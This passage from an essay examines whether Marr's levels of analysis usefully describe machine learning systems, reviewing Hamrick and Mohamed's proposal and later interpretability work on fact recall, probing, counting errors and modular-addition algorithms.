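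*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* gives another reason to keep the levels. They let researchers define an ability mathematically, as a problem to solve, without committing to how a brain solves it. For example, computer scientists can study how hard the traveling salesman problem is before choosing an algorithm. Pillow objected to the levels' status as the default framework, but even he did not want to discard them altogether.

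His objections apply to some engineered systems more than others. Designers choose the goal of a program, so it usually makes sense for them to start there. But nobody has a full theory of what makes a picture a picture of a cat, so designers of object recognition systems define the goal through labelled examples, which leaves much less for a computational-level analysis to explain.

Pillow accepts that the levels separate clearly in digital computers, where one can discuss sorting, particular sorting algorithms and the hardware separately. Neural networks usually run on digital computers, and engineers can move a trained network from one chip to another with little effect on what it does. A network's architecture is harder to separate from its abilities, and Pillow notes that the architecture and the learning rule are often fundamental to what a network can compute. According to *A Turing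 Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, Tomaso Poggio, who helped Marr propose the levels, questioned 42 years later whether they are separable, given modern tools for optimising models. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) similarly treats the levels as interdependent, since practical constraints at lower levels limit the choice of algorithm. The levels also depend on each other in Hamrick and Mohamed's own example, because they relaxed the salesman's goal after considering how long an exact algorithm would take.

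The objection about recurrent networks applies fully, since these are engineered systems to begin with. The salesman's heuristic is just as hard to place.

### Whether disagreement about levels is useful

Hamrick and Mohamed called disputes over classification desirable because they expose assumptions, but in Pillow's experience such debates do not produce meaningful answers. Neither Pillow nor Hamrick and Mohamed measured the effect of these debates.

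The dispute of the 1980s gives some support to both views. It exposed Broadbent's assumption that psychology is concerned only with the computational level, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had to state exactly what structure they thought networks lacked. But Rumelhart and McClelland ended their reply by saying that general arguments about levels would not decide between theories of memory, and that what would matter was how well each theory explained the facts. Griffiths and colleagues were still answering Fodor and Pylyshyn 37 years later, and their new evidence came from researchers who had built and tested better networks.

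Much of the difficulty with classifying recurrent networks goes away if one classifies claims about a network instead of the network itself. Suppose a neuroscientist trains a network to remember a tone for a few seconds. They might use it to show what the task requires, to suggest that the brain stores the tone in a similar way, or to suggest that the network's units correspond to particular cells. A discovery about the brain's wiring could refute the claim about cells without affecting the claim about the task. Pillow says the classification depends on how one frames the problem, and the other side in a debate needs to know that framing. Griffiths and colleagues make a similar point about formal logic, which can describe either the correct answer to a problem or the steps people take to reach it.

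Choosing a level of analysis only helps if people keep to it. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* argues that supporters of the idea that the brain reasons by the rules of probability move between Marr's levels without committing to any, so that evidence against the theory at one level never counts against it. Hamrick and Mohamed ask researchers to refer explicitly to the levels when they argue, which would make such moves easier to notice. They are right to welcome disagreement when each side also says what evidence would count against its claim, but they do not set this condition.

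### Other ways of dividing a system

The informal frameworks that Hamrick and Mohamed considered too narrow avoid some of these problems. Describing a system by its architecture and loss raises no puzzle about recurrent networks, because recurrence is part of the architecture. For the learned heuristic in the travelling salesman problem, the architecture is the network that scores cities, and the loss might depend on the length of the resulting tours. This describes how the heuristic is trained but leaves out the hand-written search around it and the reason for wanting short tours. The division into algorithm, software and hardware describes the search well but fits the learned heuristic poorly, because the important part of the heuristic's software is a set of weights.

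The four-level version that Marr and Poggio set out in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976) fits better. In the salesman program, the computation would be the goal of a short tour, the algorithm the heuristic search, the mechanism the hand-written rule or trained network that scores the cities, and the hardware the chips. The network is then on a separate level from the hardware, although one could still object that changing the network alters the procedure. Marr and Poggio called the levels only "nearly independent" and wrote that the choice of algorithm depends on the available mechanisms as well as on the problem. That is closer to Pillow's view than the three-level scheme is.

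Pillow takes the variety of such schemes as evidence that Marr's three levels are arbitrary. The history partly supports him. Poggio recalls that he and Marr started from the levels that he and Werner Reichardt had used to study the fly's visual system: cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. But a scheme chosen for a purpose can still serve it well. For an engineered system, a reasonable test is whether designers can change one level without changing the others. The salesman program passes this test fairly well with four levels. None of them covers the training that produced the heuristic, and Poggio later proposed adding learning as a further level.

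## Applying the levels to what a network has learned

Much of the published follow-up to Hamrick and Mohamed's proposal comes from interpretability, the study of what trained networks represent and compute internally, but most of it mentions their paper only briefly. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, credit Hamrick and Mohamed in one sentence with showing that levels help researchers analyse and compare models' performance. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, also give their paper one sentence, citing it as an earlier application of Marr's levels to machine learning. Davies and Khakzar (2024) respond most fully, with a critical paragraph in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*.

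### The learning procedure and the trained network

Davies and Khakzar object that Hamrick and Mohamed apply the levels to the learning process. In the DQN example, the algorithmic level contains Q-learning. Applying the levels this way helps people question design decisions, but it doesn't explain what the trained network represents or what method it follows when it plays.

In Pong, an agent that follows the ball and one that takes the shortcut of relying on the opponent's paddle can have the same goal, learning procedure and type of network. Hamrick and Mohamed's analysis would therefore describe them identically at all three levels, leaving out the difference in what they learned.

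Davies and Khakzar add that without some method of interpretation, one can apply the levels to a trained network only trivially. One could call the lists of numbers inside it its representations and the calculations that turn an input into an output its algorithm. This description fits every neural network, so it explains nothing about a particular one. Hamrick and Mohamed's analysis of the vision network comes close to this, since its algorithmic level specifies a convolutional network but not what the filters have learned to detect.

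In a footnote, Davies and Khakzar also say that all of the paper's examples consider only algorithms, not representations, at the middle level. This is wrong, because Hamrick and Mohamed discuss different ways to represent the travelling-salesman problem, and in the hospital example they ask how to encode extreme values and the times of events. But designers choose these representations before training, so Davies and Khakzar's main criticism still holds. It applies best to the DQN example, and less well to the travelling-salesman example, where the heuristic search is a procedure for solving problems, not for learning.

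Hamrick and Mohamed could answer that they had a different purpose. They wrote that researchers had traditionally used the levels to reverse-engineer biological behaviour, whereas their paper used them to structure and compare machine learning methods. That reply is fair for someone choosing between Q-learning and SARSA, but less convincing for the debates that motivated the paper. Marcus's complaint about the paddle was about what DQN had learned, and whether people can trust a network in a hospital also depends partly on what it has learned.

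Hamrick and Mohamed mention Poggio's proposal to make learning its own level as a possible remedy, but they do not apply it to their examples. For DQN, the new level could hold Q-learning, the optimizer and the replay buffer, which would leave the algorithmic level to describe the method the trained agent uses. Vilas and colleagues report that a version of the proposal also includes evolution. They think both additions would be hard to adapt to artificial networks, because the goals and constraints of biological learning do not carry over easily.

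A simpler remedy is to treat the training process and the trained network as two systems and analyse each at Marr's three levels. The goal of training a language model is to reduce its errors in predicting text, and the method is to adjust its weights. The trained model may be able to translate sentences or recall facts, and each ability can have its own method. Q-learning then belongs to the analysis of training and the agent's way of finding the ball to the analysis of the trained network, so they don't have to share a level.

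### How a language model might recall a fact

Vilas and colleagues show how one could analyze a trained network, using the example of a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". At the computational level, they define a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, here France, capital and Paris. The task is to supply the attribute given the subject and the relation. They also ask why a model would have this ability, the question that Bechtel and Shagrir thought most commentators neglected. Part of Vilas and colleagues' answer is that people expect truthful information from a chatbot.

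At the algorithmic level, Hamrick and Mohamed outline a candidate procedure based on earlier interpretability research. The model raises the scores of words associated with France, words associated with capitals, and words associated with the two together. It then combines the scores and picks the word with the highest result. "Paris" wins because it gets support from both France and capitals, while "wine" gets support only from France and "Rome" only from capitals.

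Like Marr and Poggio in 1976, Vilas and colleagues add a level between the algorithm and its implementation for the basic operations that make up the algorithm. One candidate for such an operation is a memory made of paired patterns, in which a "key" detects something in the input, such as a mention of France, and its "value" outputs the associated information. At the implementation level, researchers then identify which layers of the network contain these memories.

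Vilas and colleagues want all four levels because many interpretability researchers stop once they have located the part of a network that affects a behaviour. These researchers switch off or replace part of the network's activity, see the behaviour change, and treat that part as the explanation. But research on GPT models found that even when certain layers carry a fact, changing those layers may not edit the fact effectively. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step account of recall might have given researchers a more accurate idea of what the layers do. This is plausible, but they did not test it experimentally. They do propose a demanding standard for such tests. If the supposed mechanism were absent, the method should be likely to reveal that.

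### What internal activity can hide

Davies and Khakzar divide research at the middle level into semantic interpretation, which studies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies the operations it performs on those representations. A common semantic method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present. But a powerful probe can learn the property by itself, so its success may reveal little about the network.

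A clear picture of a network's representations can still mislead people about its computation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard. It learned both perfectly, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one for about 5%. A researcher who looked for the strongest patterns would find the easy feature and could miss the hard one.

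Comparisons between networks had the same problem. The network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in other types of network, including transformers, the type used in most language models.

Simplified descriptions carry a related risk. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, a blog post about the same line of research, explains that a simplified version of a network may match the original on data like the training data but differ on unfamiliar data. This matters for complaints like Marcus's, which concern what a network does when the situation changes.

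### Predicting errors from the training objective

Ku and colleagues begin with the training objective because people write it, and so understand it better than anything else about a large language model. The main objective is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. They therefore expect a model to do better when the correct answer is common text, even in tasks where how common it is should make no difference.

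Counting is one such task. Suppose a model reads a list of 29 letters and its imperfect count favours 29 over 30 by two to one. Suppose also that "30" appears ten times as often as "29" in ordinary text. A good predictor of text takes both into account, which gives odds of 2 × 1/10, or one to five, against the correct answer. If it picks answers in proportion to these odds, it will be right about 17% of the time. For a list of 30 letters and an equally good count, the odds are 2 × 10, or twenty to one, in favour of the correct answer, and the model will be right about 95% of the time. (These odds are invented to illustrate the reasoning.)

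Ku and colleagues report that R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. It counted the letters correctly in 97% of 30-letter lists but only 17% of 29-letter lists. It correctly decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13% when the answer was an improbable sequence of words.

These figures are now out of date. Later models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers also train them with rewards, so predicting text is only part of their objective. A model that counts a list one letter at a time can rely less on how common a number is. A new analysis of such a model would have to start from all of its training, and might predict different errors.

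The experiment weakens one part of Davies and Khakzar's criticism, which is that Hamrick and Mohamed's analysis of training is "orthogonal" to the question of what a network has learned. Ku and colleagues use the training objective to predict specific weaknesses in trained models. Researchers can't learn from the objective which method a network uses, but they can use it to help decide where to look for mistakes.

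At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues borrow methods from psychology. Researchers asked GPT-3 to rate how similar musical notes are. Its ratings fell as the notes got further apart but rose again for notes an octave apart, as people's ratings do. In a word-association test, GPT-4 often linked "Julia" with home and "Ben" with management, although it advised against stereotypes when asked directly whether women are poor managers. Such tests can reveal associations in a model whose weights are secret, but several internal procedures could produce the same answers.

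At the implementation level, researchers can intervene in the network. In activation patching, they replace the activity at one point in the network and see how the output changes. Ku and colleagues cite work that used it to identify "induction heads", components that help a model learn from examples in its prompt.

### A disagreement about modular addition

Research on modular addition comes closest to fulfilling Hamrick and Mohamed's promise. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Interpretability researchers trained small networks on this very simple task and disagreed about what the networks had learned.

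Neel Nanda and colleagues found a transformer that did modular addition by placing each number on a circle and adding the angles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The total is 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found networks that used the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. All pairs whose answer is 2 have midpoints on the line through 7 and 1, so the line gives the answer. Researchers named the first method the clock and the second the pizza, and found that a single network can contain both. Networks therefore seem able to learn different algorithms for the same task.

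McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both methods carry out one overall strategy. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. An example is 50 + 51, wrapping round at 91. Divided by 7, the two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2, so the answer must leave 3, as do 3, 10, 17 and so on. Divided by 13, they leave 11 and 12, which add up to 23, so the answer must leave 10, as do 10, 23, 36 and so on. The answer is 10, the only number below 91 in both lists.

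The networks use blurred versions of these lists. A typical neuron responds to numbers that lie close together when you go round the circle in steps of a certain size. Each group of neurons uses a different step size and only narrows down the answer, but together the groups give the correct answer the most support. McCracken and colleagues showed mathematically that the number of groups needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the number at which addition wraps round. The number of groups in their trained networks followed the same trend.

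They tested networks with one to four layers. When they replaced the activity of every neuron in the simpler type of network with waves of the predicted kind, the network still got every test answer right. Deeper transformers also needed a more complex kind of wave.

McCracken and colleagues connect the earlier disagreement to Marr's levels only in an appendix, where they cite Hamrick and Mohamed among others. They blame much of the confusion on comparisons that did not distinguish levels of abstraction. Earlier researchers used "algorithm" for what a circuit, a small group of connected components, does with one step size. McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, which two networks can share even if their circuits differ.

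Hamrick and Mohamed hoped to prevent this sort of misunderstanding, but the levels did not resolve it here. McCracken and colleagues did not formally use the levels in their main analysis, though they call them helpful as a "retrospective lens". They needed new mathematics and many trained networks to find the shared strategy. If the earlier researchers had discussed levels, they might have said what they meant by an algorithm and still not learned how much the clock and the pizza had in common.

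McCracken and colleagues also assign the strategy to Marr's computational level. In the cash register example, modular addition would belong to that level, and a particular way of doing it would belong to the algorithmic level.

### The same parts at different levels

Other researchers' assignments differ too. The table shows the levels at which five papers place the same parts of a system. A blank means the paper does not assign that part to a level in its own analysis.

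| Part of the system | Hamrick and Mohamed | Vilas and colleagues | Davies and Khakzar | Ku and colleagues | McCracken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Computational | | | Computational | |
| Learning procedure | Algorithmic, but the optimizer is implementation | Implementation | | | |
| Architecture | Implementation in DQN, algorithmic in the vision network | Implementation | | | |
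| Overall procedure the network has learned | | Algorithmic | Algorithmic | Algorithmic | Computational |
| Learned circuits | | Implementation | Algorithmic | Implementation | |
| Hardware | Implementation | | | | |

Two people could use Marr's terms correctly by their own definitions and still misunderstand each other. Suppose one says that two networks differ at the algorithmic level. In Hamrick and Mohamed's DQN example, this would mean that the networks learned by different procedures. For Vilas and colleagues, it would mean that the networks follow different steps, and for Davies and Khakzar, it could mean that the networks contain different circuits.

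Some of the mismatch is harmless. Hamrick and Mohamed mostly describe how people design a system, whereas the interpretability researchers describe a finished network, so "implementation" means software and graphics processors in the first case and the network's own units and weights in the second. Hamrick and Mohamed also place architecture at two levels because they analyse DQN first as a whole and then analyse its vision network separately. Stating the system and the question before assigning a level would remove these ambiguities, but not the disagreement about circuits, because the researchers who disagree about them are all describing trained networks.

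New versions of the scheme keep appearing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which offers a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, splits Marr's implementation level into three: a system's internal causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's interaction with its environment. These distinctions may matter for consciousness, but an engineer choosing a learning procedure would have little use for them.

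The levels can be useful as a set of questions even when the boundaries between them are unclear. Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, but they still use the levels to decide which methods from psychology and neuroscience to try. Vilas and colleagues use them to sort existing interpretability research and look for gaps. They found plenty of work on locating components, but saw a need for more work that defines an ability formally and checks whether a network could compute it at all. A researcher can act on that finding without deciding whether a circuit is an algorithm or an implementation.
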